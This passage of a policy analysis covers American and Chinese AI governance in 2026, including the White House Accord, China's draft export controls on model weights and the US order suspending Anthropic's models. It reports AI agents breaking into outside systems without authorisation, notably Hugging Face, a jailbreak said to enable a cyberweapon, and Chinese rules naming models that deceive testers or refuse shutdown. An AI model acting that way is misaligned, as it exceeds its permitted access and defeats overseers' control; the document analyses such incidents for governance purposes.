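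Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first responded to Mythos by calling it a revolutionary step that would keep the United States ahead of China, the Miami Herald reported, although he put the American lead at only three to six months. In May he said the Treasury was helping the 11 largest banks repair vulnerabilities, with smaller banks to follow, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected similar leaps from Google and OpenAI and was confident of a "smooth transition".

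Bessent still ranked the dangers differently from most people who worry about catastrophic risk, saying in June that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. The remark is quoted in Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Trump had already signed an order on 2 June that gave the government early access to some frontier models. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls this a notable departure from the administration's deregulatory approach. The Congressional Research Service found some of the new order's tasks similar to those in the order Trump had revoked, although the new order does not require licensing.

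From July, OpenAI and then other developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems without authorisation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). The administration had spoken about AI risk largely in terms of hostile people and states, which did not fit a system that attacked someone without being instructed to.

### Trump's September statements

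In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump criticised warnings that AI could "kill us all" or that robots would attack people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He described AI as a winner-take-all race with China and said America was ahead "by a lot", a more confident estimate than Bessent's few months. He also said the government would monitor the technology and use existing law enforcement powers when necessary.

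Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took a more measured tone at the Security Council the next day. He listed the administration's measures, including tests of new models with their developers and clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. He concluded that there was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures (News, *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’*, 2026). He was arguing that present measures are adequate, which assumes that there is some risk for them to address.

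Kratsios also told the other governments that America's representatives would "legislate and regulate" for Americans and that they should do the same for their own people. He objected to regulation by a global body, not to all regulation, and had made the same objection in India in February, before Mythos. The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* quotes him saying even then that the administration had taken this position "many times". The events of the spring and summer seem to have had little effect on that position.

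Later that week Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Trump nevertheless said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

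Three days after he rejected brakes, which would slow AI development itself, Trump signed a document that consisted almost entirely of guardrails. A guardrail may be a test, an audit or a limit on what an agent can do.

### The term "super intelligence"

On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" wherever the law allows. The order, published in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, presents the new name as a better description of today's most capable systems. Trump had earlier told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

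Safety researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Trump's order gives the term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law, which covers even fairly simple software that makes predictions or recommendations, so a program that recommends films could count. This makes some statements sound more alarming than they are. When Kratsios rejected a global "scheme of control for superintelligence", he was opposing international regulation of AI, not saying that nobody should control a machine smarter than humanity.

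Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) concludes that the order changes very little for now because it imposes no duties on private parties and carries no penalties. Trump went further in a post on 8 October, saying that the White House regards anyone who keeps using the old term as "THE ENEMY". The order may matter more later, because it gave Kratsios 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition. Only Congress can adopt one, but a broader or narrower definition could change which products existing AI laws cover.

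### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day, together with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. In the one-page text, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length, each company commits itself to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems "in unintended ways".
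2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer adds significantly to what the administration had said before. It mentions alignment and covers harm a model might do without anyone intending it. This is loss of control on a modest scale, and the president signed a document that treats it as something companies must prevent. The accord does not discuss extinction or systems that seize power, and its signatories could have disagreed completely about both.

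Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" (ABP Live, *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*). Speaking the same day, Vance favoured working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord is "morally binding", which in practice means voluntary, but the signatories added that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations.

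There are good reasons to doubt that the accord can do much by itself. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Each company can choose its own evaluator, who judges whether the controls operate "as intended", so a company with weak controls that worked as designed might pass. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. The layers also rely on monitoring during deployment, which does not work for downloaded weights.

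*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, is more favourable. It argues that public promises may be enforceable because the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks them. This is plausible, but it would work better against a clear breach, such as never appointing an auditor, than against a company that appoints a lenient one. The paper also values the accord's flexibility, since fixed rules may not suit models that change quickly. However, Cato objects that the accord leaves the government's role unclear, including when and on what grounds officials may intervene.

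### November: Bessent and Trump in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the administration's fullest account of shared risk on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the new dialogue with China would guard against common dangers and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". That last phrase resembles the Chinese one about AI remaining under human control, and is much closer to Xi's language than anything Vance said in Paris.

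Bessent was speaking a week before a trip to China, though, to an audience interested in better relations. His remark shows what American officials were prepared to discuss with China, but it was not a rule for American companies. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries and continued to present the relationship as a competition.

Trump's speech to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit on 19 November was less accommodating than his talk of "joint guardrails" with Xi. *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) quotes him as calling AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people must manage very carefully. He then said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI".

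By "anything to control", he probably meant international control and any rules he considered a threat to growth. Taken literally, the words would rule out the accord he had signed seven weeks earlier, and probably the careful management he had just recommended. The longer extracts in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* also support the narrower reading, since much of the speech was about American investment, exports and prosperity.

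The president's tone had softened since September, when he mocked people who predicted disaster. But he did not explain which elements were bad, and he had already promised some monitoring at the United Nations. One sentence is not enough to conclude that he had changed his mind.

### Which claims the administration accepts

The administration accepts that AI creates serious dangers, at least from misuse. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because officials responded to that threat by working with banks, seeking early access to models and asking companies for controls. The Action Plan and the accord also cover biological and chemical threats. The accord and Bessent's speech suggest that the administration also accepts, in a more limited way, that AI might act outside human direction. Trump's only clear statement about extinction in this period ridiculed the idea.

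The administration prefers voluntary commitments, and Vance and Trump have both presented regulation as a threat to American leadership. But Kratsios expects Congress to legislate, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its terms could become law. These officials seem to disagree with advocates of regulation partly over its timing and form. An advocate would reply that the accord's signatories are rivals, and that a president who tells them to win a race gives each of them a reason to interpret voluntary promises loosely. A supporter of the accord can answer that a statute written in 2025 would probably not have covered the agent incidents of 2026.

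The administration has rejected an international regulator much more firmly. Kratsios did so in February and September, and Trump in September and November, in nearly the same words each time. The administration does accept international arrangements that leave each government to make its own rules. These include an alert channel with China and a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, which it signed with nine partner countries four days before the APEC speech.

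Bessent's remarks in May help explain how an administration can hold all these views at once. He said he did not think there would be talks with China if China were leading, and that the United States would put its own "best practices" and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world". On this view, safety depends on American leadership, so a measure that slowed American companies could increase the danger even if it made each model safer. The argument is strongest for misuse by a hostile state, which would gain from having the better model. It is weaker for an accident in which an American system escapes its developer's control, because a lead over China would not prevent it.

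### Comparisons of American and Chinese documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic attempt to compare American and Chinese texts, in *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They read more than 40 policy and corporate governance documents in the original languages and classified the contents with an adapted version of the categories in AGORA, the same archive that holds the copy of the Action Plan. They then compared which risks the documents named and which methods of governance they recommended.

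Siddiqui and colleagues found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, which they concluded would be promising for talks. Documents from both countries expressed concern about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems, supported involving many different groups in governance, and described a role for AI in improving safety.

The method finds shared topics well, but two parties can share a topic and still disagree about it. An American company worried about reliability may be thinking of a chatbot's errors, while a Chinese regulator may be thinking of an industrial control system. Reading the Chinese originals avoids some translation errors, but *anquan* is still ambiguous because it can mean either "safety" or "security". Company documents may also be poor evidence of what a government would accept. The strongest overlaps are on fairly ordinary AI governance problems,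 so they are weak evidence of agreement about mass death or loss of control.

The study also dates from May 2025, before the Action Plan and versions 2.0 and 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The table compares the main texts only on catastrophic risk and gives a rough idea of what has happened since.

| Period | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's order: weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade human control | Global AI Governance Initiative: AI must always remain under human control |
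| July to September 2025 | Action Plan: cyber and biological misuse, with research on control | Framework 2.0: misuse that could end in catastrophe, and loss of control as a separate danger |
| September 2026 | White House Accord: cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack without authorisation | Framework 3.0: models that deceive testers or refuse to shut down, and limits on what agents may do |

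Chinese and American texts on loss of control differed most in 2025, when China's TC260 made preventing it a principle and the American plan treated it mainly as a research problem. They moved closer in September 2026, when documents published two weeks apart both addressed AI that acts without permission. Both rely on the organisations that build or run the systems to supervise them.

This comparison is limited because it relies on a few prominent documents that differ in authority. A president signed the American ones or had them written, while a standards committee issued the Chinese frameworks. The foreign export controls that Framework 3.0 lists as a risk are mostly American. Officials from the two countries could probably agree on a list of things an AI agent should never do and still find that one side considers the other's safety measure a danger.

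## What China's rules do to open-weight releases

Chinese companies may still publish the weights of their most capable models, but since 16 October 2026 they appear to have to register with the commerce ministry first. The ministry has also proposed treating each such release as an export that requires a licence, which it would grant automatically. The effect on open weights will depend largely on whether officials still grant the licence when a model worries them.

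### The rules before October 2026

Official support for open source goes back to the 2017 AI plan, and later statements, including Xi's speech in Shanghai, repeated it in similar words. Officials can take these texts as guidance to favor open source, but a company can't cite them as giving it a right to publish.

China's 2023 regulation on generative AI is binding, but it governs services offered to the public in China, such as chatbots. Posting weights on a download site does not by itself count as providing such a service. If someone in China builds a public chatbot on those weights, the chatbot's provider must comply. The regulation therefore does little to restrict what people abroad download.

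Export law hardly covered large models either. The commerce ministry's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026), a legal guide for Chinese manufacturers, identifies two entries directly about AI in the version that took effect in July 2025, one on interactive interfaces and one on personalised recommendations. Both date from 2020. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), officials added algorithms to the list that year after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American assets were sold.

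Reports of a stricter approach appeared in July 2026, the week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Regulators led by the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and other AI and chip companies, according to a Financial Times report that the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) relayed in *陸將嚴控AI技術出口*. They discussed how to stop Western companies from buying advanced Chinese technology and start-ups. They also considered limiting the transfer of key training data abroad and letting foreigners use models through the cloud but not download the weights.

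A ban on foreign downloads would in practice have ended open release, since anyone in China could send the file abroad. But most of the ideas were still under discussion, and some companies warned officials that the stricter ones would slow Chinese AI and make it less competitive. The account came from unnamed sources, and neither the ministry nor the companies responded to requests for comment.

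### What Announcement 48 covers

The commerce and science ministries published a milder proposal on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 5 in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. It would prohibit the export of 6 of the AI technologies and restrict the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订* by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). In written answers to reporters (2026), the commerce ministry stressed that the great majority of AI technology could still be exported freely.

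The most important entry for open weights restricts the "core technology" of large models. This covers weights, key checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
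- its capability is at a "global leading level", which means a place in the world's top ten

Newspapers disagreed about how these tests combine. The Straits Times described restrictions on models that were trained on "important data" and also had two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) presented important data and the technical thresholds as separate grounds for control.

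Shivam's version matches the reading of the draft by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, which describes the three tests as alternatives (替代性) and treats important data as a separate entry with its own exceptions. A model that qualifies for one of those exceptions can still fall under the core-technology entry, which would not make sense if data and size were parts of a single test. Analyses in National Law Review (2026) and ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, also describe the tests as alternatives. A sufficiently large model would therefore need a licence even if its developer trained it entirely on public data.

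The computing threshold is the same as the one in Biden's 2023 order, but no Chinese model had reached it when the draft came out. ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October, the Chinese models with the most training compute had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models had crossed the two-trillion-parameter threshold: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Parameters are probably the better measure for China, because its developers are short of chips and often build models that use only a small part of the network for each task. These models can be very large but take less computing power to train than others of the same size. But developers choose the number of parameters, so they could keep a model just below the threshold.

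The top-ten test could apply much more widely. A model might qualify on overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or some other measure, and the ministries haven't named a ranking body. Since rankings often differ, officials would have considerable discretion over which models to include.

The ministries would also prohibit the export of large models trained on "core data" and then offered as services. They would restrict the export of those trained on "important data", a less sensitive category that the internet regulator defines broadly as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if leaked. Both rules apply even if the data stays in China. The important-data rule exempts a developer if the data was lawfully public. It also exempts a developer that used no more than 0.1 per cent of such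 data, took the necessary security measures, gained no substantial boost to core research in the field concerned, and built a model that does not reproduce the data in its output.

Other entries are closer to the usual idea of catastrophic misuse. The ministries would prohibit the export of certain AI technology that generates malicious code and disguises it from defenders, and restrict some AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to classify a system by its technical indicators, actual functions and intended use. A general-purpose model that is very good at hacking but wasn't designed for it would be difficult to classify this way. The developer could not publish the model if officials counted its hacking ability as prohibited technology, but could export it with an automatic licence if they counted it only as a large model.

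### Four ways to supply a model abroad

The commerce ministry's basic test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. The table shows how the test applies to a model that falls under the core-technology entry.

| Arrangement | What leaves China | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers use the model online from servers in China | Answers to their requests | No technology-export licence |
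| A foreign cloud company receives the weights under a contract | The weights | An ordinary export licence |
| The developer runs the model on its own servers abroad | The weights, though the developer keeps them | An export licence, possibly automatic |
| The developer publishes the weights | The weights, for anyone to download | An automatic export licence |

The ministry has now said that access to a large model through an app, a website or a programming interface does not count as exporting the algorithm. This settles a doubt raised by Chinese lawyers in Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025), who thought that letting foreigners call an algorithm remotely might count. However, National Law Review warns that calling something a service does not determine whether it involves an export, because a company that serves customers from servers abroad must first move the weights there, and that move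 needs its own assessment. The ministry also exempts "lightweight" models that run on a customer's own device, but it has not defined "lightweight".

A contract with a foreign cloud company would face the fullest review. Z.AI already offers its models through Amazon's cloud. Under the existing procedure for restricted technology, a company applies to its provincial commerce department before signing a contract. Officials review the technology and issue a letter of intent, and the company then signs the contract and applies for an export licence. Keeping the intellectual property doesn't exempt the company, because the foreign customer would still gain the ability to run the model.

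Deploying a model on the developer's own servers also counts as an export, even though no other company receives anything. The ministry says an automatic licence may apply where the risk is "relatively controllable", and gives a company's own overseas cloud as an example. An automatic licence is easy to justify on safety grounds in that case, because the developer can still monitor users and withdraw the model.

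The reason for giving a public release the same treatment is less clear. The ministry wants to support an open-source ecosystem, and says an automatic licence would let companies export almost as soon as they report (即报即出). Yet a company would face a fuller review for giving its weights to one carefully chosen foreign bank than for releasing them to the whole world.

The ministries would exclude AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so companies may be able to avoid the fuller review by publishing first. Kimi K3's published weights would stay outside the controls despite the model's size. National Law Review points out that the exclusion does not help with a first release, because the technology is not yet public at that point. The exclusion presumably would not cover checkpoints or training code that the company kept private, either.

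Officials can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so they can intervene effectively only before the first release. The proposed licence would give them a procedure for intervening then. The ministries have not yet explained who would qualify for automatic approval, how long it would take or whether officials could refuse. ChinaTalk notes that companies whose very large models are nearly ready have an incentive to release them before the rules become final.

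Even so, the draft is much gentler than the ideas reported in July. Regulators had then talked about blocking foreign downloads and stopping foreign manufacturers from making advanced chips designed by Chinese companies. In October the ministries offered automatic licences for both open release and chip production abroad. They say they listened to the main companies while drafting, and the companies' objections may have had some effect.

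### The registration already in force

The ministries introduced one requirement without waiting for comments. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue. The commerce ministry said it wants to gauge demand for such exports and guard against potential risks.

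The Hong Kong news agency 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists four situations in which companies must register:

1. They transfer ownership of the technology abroad.
2. They license Chinese technology for use abroad.
3. The technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity.
4. The commerce ministry tells them to register for some other reason.

The third situation resembles that of Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk argues that export rules would now cover a similar sale.

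An open release best fits the second situation, because the developer gives foreigners permission to use the model. The registration form also includes a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk. But on 20 November, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin, still described the scope of the registration duty as unsettled.

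At least two companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, have reportedly registered. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, reported that both had gone through the procedure smoothly and completed "open-sourcing and overseas licensing". The Chinese technology site IT之家 repeated the claim the next day in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, without identifying the models or explaining which company had done what. Neither company had a model on ChinaTalk's list of those above two trillion parameters, so they may have registered because of a top-ten ranking, a larger new model or caution.

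Registration is a filing, not an approval, as National Law Review explains. The report suggests that it need not delay a release by more than a few days, but the report came from a state outlet with an obvious interest in reassuring foreign users, and it is a poor guide to the future licences.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and a final catalogue does not seem to have followed quickly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls the changes a proposal. This is weak evidence, because the article also describes the consultation as open, so the firm may have written it before 15 November. The safest conclusion is that registration was the only new duty known to be in force in early December.

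### What continued releases reveal about official thinking

Chinese companies have kept publishing strong models, and Webster infers that officials have not seen an unacceptable risk in them, because otherwise they would have stopped the releases. This is a sensible way to read a government that explains few of its decisions, but it assumes that officials could have acted, that they knew enough to judge the risk, and that outsiders would have noticed if they had acted.

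The Chinese authorities could have restricted open-weight releases, even though no catalogue entry was written with large models in mind. Under the revised Foreign Trade Law, in force since March 2026, the commerce ministry can temporarily restrict the export of a technology outside the catalogue if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. The Manus case shows that the authorities are also willing to undo a major transaction. The continued releases are therefore some evidence that the authorities tolerate them.

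It is less clear that officials knew enough to judge a model's dangers. When companies register an export, they report the recipient, country, technology, intended use and expected value. This information would not show whether the model can help a novice make a weapon or whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning. Officials may have other sources, such as the developers' own tests, but a successful registration is not evidence that anyone examined the model for these dangers.

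Outsiders might also not learn of a refusal. The lawyers writing in Mondaq in 2025 found no public record of export licence decisions and reported that officials decided case by case. If an official asked a company to keep a model closed, it could look to the public as if the company had simply changed its mind. The public learned of the successful DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations because a state outlet chose to publicise them.

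The July meetings also complicate the inference. Officials were considering a block on foreign downloads while releases continued, so the lack of a ban didn't mean they were content with open releases. However, they were reportedly worried that Western companies would acquire Chinese technology, not that criminals would misuse it. Webster's inference therefore holds only in a modest form. By late 2026, Chinese officials had probably not found a danger in open weights that they thought outweighed the benefits, though they may not have looked very hard for one.

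### Safety, know-how or leverage

The commerce ministry presents the AI controls mainly as a safety measure. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an English summary in the state newspaper Global Times, reports the ministry's concern that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. The entry on malicious code fits this explanation well. So does a biomedical entry that would ban the export of certain techniques for modifying pathogens, with none of the exemptions that apply to other biomedical technology.

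The rules for large models fit less well with the aim of preventing accidents or attacks. Developers have the least control over misuse when they release a model publicly, yet the rules make public release one of the easiest ways to send a model out of China. The controls could also cover a model because it ranks among the world's ten safest, which would be a strange reason to restrict it if that were the aim.

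The ministry's language offers only limited support. The ministry says the controls will keep AI under human control, but it also gives "technology getting out of control" (技术失控) as a reason for the whole package, including the solar entries. Solar panels can't act on their own, so *shikong* (失控) in that sentence seems to mean that China loses control over where its technology goes.

The wish to protect know-how explains more of the draft. Foreigners could buy the products and use the online services, but they would need permission to acquire the technology behind them. The Global Times commentary *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* complains that American investment rules have led some funds to demand that Chinese companies leave China. It describes an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its team and technology to the United States. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*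 (2026), from the Hong Kong outlet HK01, similarly describes the listed technologies as core family assets (家底) that the state must protect.

Open release also fits poorly with the know-how reading, since a company that publishes its weights gives away part of its know-how. But it can keep its training code and data methods private, and the ministry evidently values the foreign users that open models attract. The safety and know-how readings overlap. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, so an official might see no need to choose between them.

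The third reading is that China wants leverage over foreigners who depend on its technology. ChinaTalk notes that recent additions to the catalogue have mostly covered fields such as rare earths and battery materials, where China's dominance gives it power over other countries. HK01 welcomes the new entries as bargaining chips against American technology controls. The ministry denies targeting any country, but it promises extra help with technology exports for cooperation among members of WAICO, the organisation founded in Shanghai in July. It could use the same discretion to make access harder for other countries.

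This would work better for private contracts than for open weights. Officials could approve a licence for a cloud company in one country and refuse one in another, but they can't keep an openly published model from Americans or take back the versions that foreign businesses already run. They could threaten to withhold the next model, but Chinese developers would then risk losing the users and trust they gained through openness.

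## What American rules and executive action do to open-weight releases

As of early November 2026, an American developer needed no federal licence to publish a model's weights, and no general ban stopped Americans from downloading Chinese models. The government has been stricter with closed models. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them for more than two weeks, and its new testing programme reportedly covers only closed models. Officials have threatened Chinese developers of open-weight models, though mainly over stolen technology. The law gives officials more power over companies than over published files.

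### From the 2024 report to the Action Plan

Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to study models whose weights anyone can obtain. In July 2024 the department advised the government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them, because it had found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that officials keep collecting evidence about marginal risk and be ready to act if the danger grew.

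In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which regulated closed model weights but not open ones. The rule, better known for limiting chip exports, required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, officials would normally refuse licences for exports to countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered models trained abroad in facilities built around American AI chips.

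The American rule did not control published weights, however much computing power had gone into them. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, quotes the exemption, which applied to any model that the public could get without restrictions on passing it on. The rule was therefore less strict about public releases than private transfers, as is China's draft of October 2026, although a Chinese developer would need an automatic licence to publish. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* attributes the American exemption to the fact that nobody can contain weights after publication. That is a good reason not to control weights that are already public, but it doesn't explain why a developer could publish new ones without permission.

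In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. But National Law Review found in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had only issued a press release and an instruction not to enforce it. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and officials could start enforcing it again without notice. The department planned to issue a replacement by 30 September 2026 that would formally rescind the old rule. The difference is small for open weights, since the old rule exempted them.

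The administration then encouraged open models in its July 2025 Action Plan. The plan argues that start-ups can use them without depending on a supplier, and that businesses and agencies can run them on data too sensitive to send to an outside company. It also argues that open models could become global standards, so the United States needs leading ones "founded on American values". The plan lets each developer choose between open and closed release, and promises help such as better access to computing power. It does not set a level of danger at which a developer should keep a model closed.

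### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Lawfare, the United States had applied export controls to chips before, but never to an AI model.

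The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the models were, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. He thought the jailbreak made a working cyberweapon possible. Anthropic replied that the tester had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government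 already knew about and other public models also had. In effect, the company was claiming that Fable's marginal risk was low.

The government eased the order in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos stayed limited to approved institutions, but Anthropic had restricted it to selected users from the start. The company promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

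All of this was possible only because Anthropic had not published the weights before the letter arrived. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised it as a model that businesses in any country could download and run themselves. Lawfare calls the release the market's reply to the order. Z.ai had almost certainly prepared the release before the order, but the order made its advertising more persuasive.

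### Threats against Chinese models, and an exemption from testing

A week after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused the company of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and export blacklisting through the Entity List would be "on the table". In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) read the two statements as a coordinated signal that the government would act.

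Officials were also considering bans. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban specific Chinese models rather than all of them, on national security grounds. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *China blows past America on AI* describes proposals in the White House and Congress to ban or severely limit open-weight models.

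The public accusations were about theft more than catastrophe, and a model built with stolen technology may be harmless. If the government banned a Chinese model because of distillation, an American open-weight model with the same dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a power grid, would remain available.

Uren opposes an outright ban on foreign open-weight models and points to a case from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the material looked the same whether a victim or an attacker had sent it. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. A ban on Chinese models would have prevented this. But Uren also expects open-weight models to become capable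 of similar attacks before long, and anyone could then remove their safeguards and use them to carry out such attacks.

The administration took a softer line on testing. Under the executive order that Trump signed in June, developers may give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials told leading AI companies in a closed meeting that the resulting framework would exclude open-weight models. The exemption seems to cover both Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, and American ones, according to Xinhua and Hess (2026), *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. Xinhua, citing the American press, says the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. It adds that officials might review open-weight models later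 if their abilities improved sharply.

These details come from unnamed people familiar with the matter, because the White House had no plans to publish the framework. According to Xinhua, the Wall Street Journal reported that developers and officials might disagree about which abilities count as state of the art.

The government loses little by exempting Chinese models. Their developers had no obvious reason to volunteer for an American test, and CAISI can download and test open-weight models after release. The government loses more by exempting American open-weight models, because these are the ones for which testing before release is most useful. The best defence of the exemption may be that American companies put most of their effort into closed models, so few of their open ones would have strong enough cyber abilities to qualify.

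Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the general approach at a conference in Las Vegas, where he praised the "tremendous role" of open-source AI and said any regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished it. But the programme is less voluntary than it sounds. Kessler had told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the June order.

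### Why a general ban is difficult

Export law looks like the obvious way to stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things it might control: a model's weights, its answers, and access to it on the developer's servers. He considers the weights the clearest case, because they are the technology itself.

Remote access to a model is much harder to fit into export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users receive answers to their questions but never see the weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend those rules to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The vote suggests that members doubted whether existing law was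 enough.

The regulations exempt published technology and software, so they usually stop covering a model's weights once the developer posts them. While the weights remain private, they are the easiest part of a model to control. In June the government used its doubtful authority over access to block two closed models, but it has no clear authority over published weights.

The department might try to act before publication by sending a developer an "is informed" letter that requires a licence before any foreigner receives the weights. This would in practice prevent a public release. The June order did not test this approach because Anthropic never intended to publish its weights.

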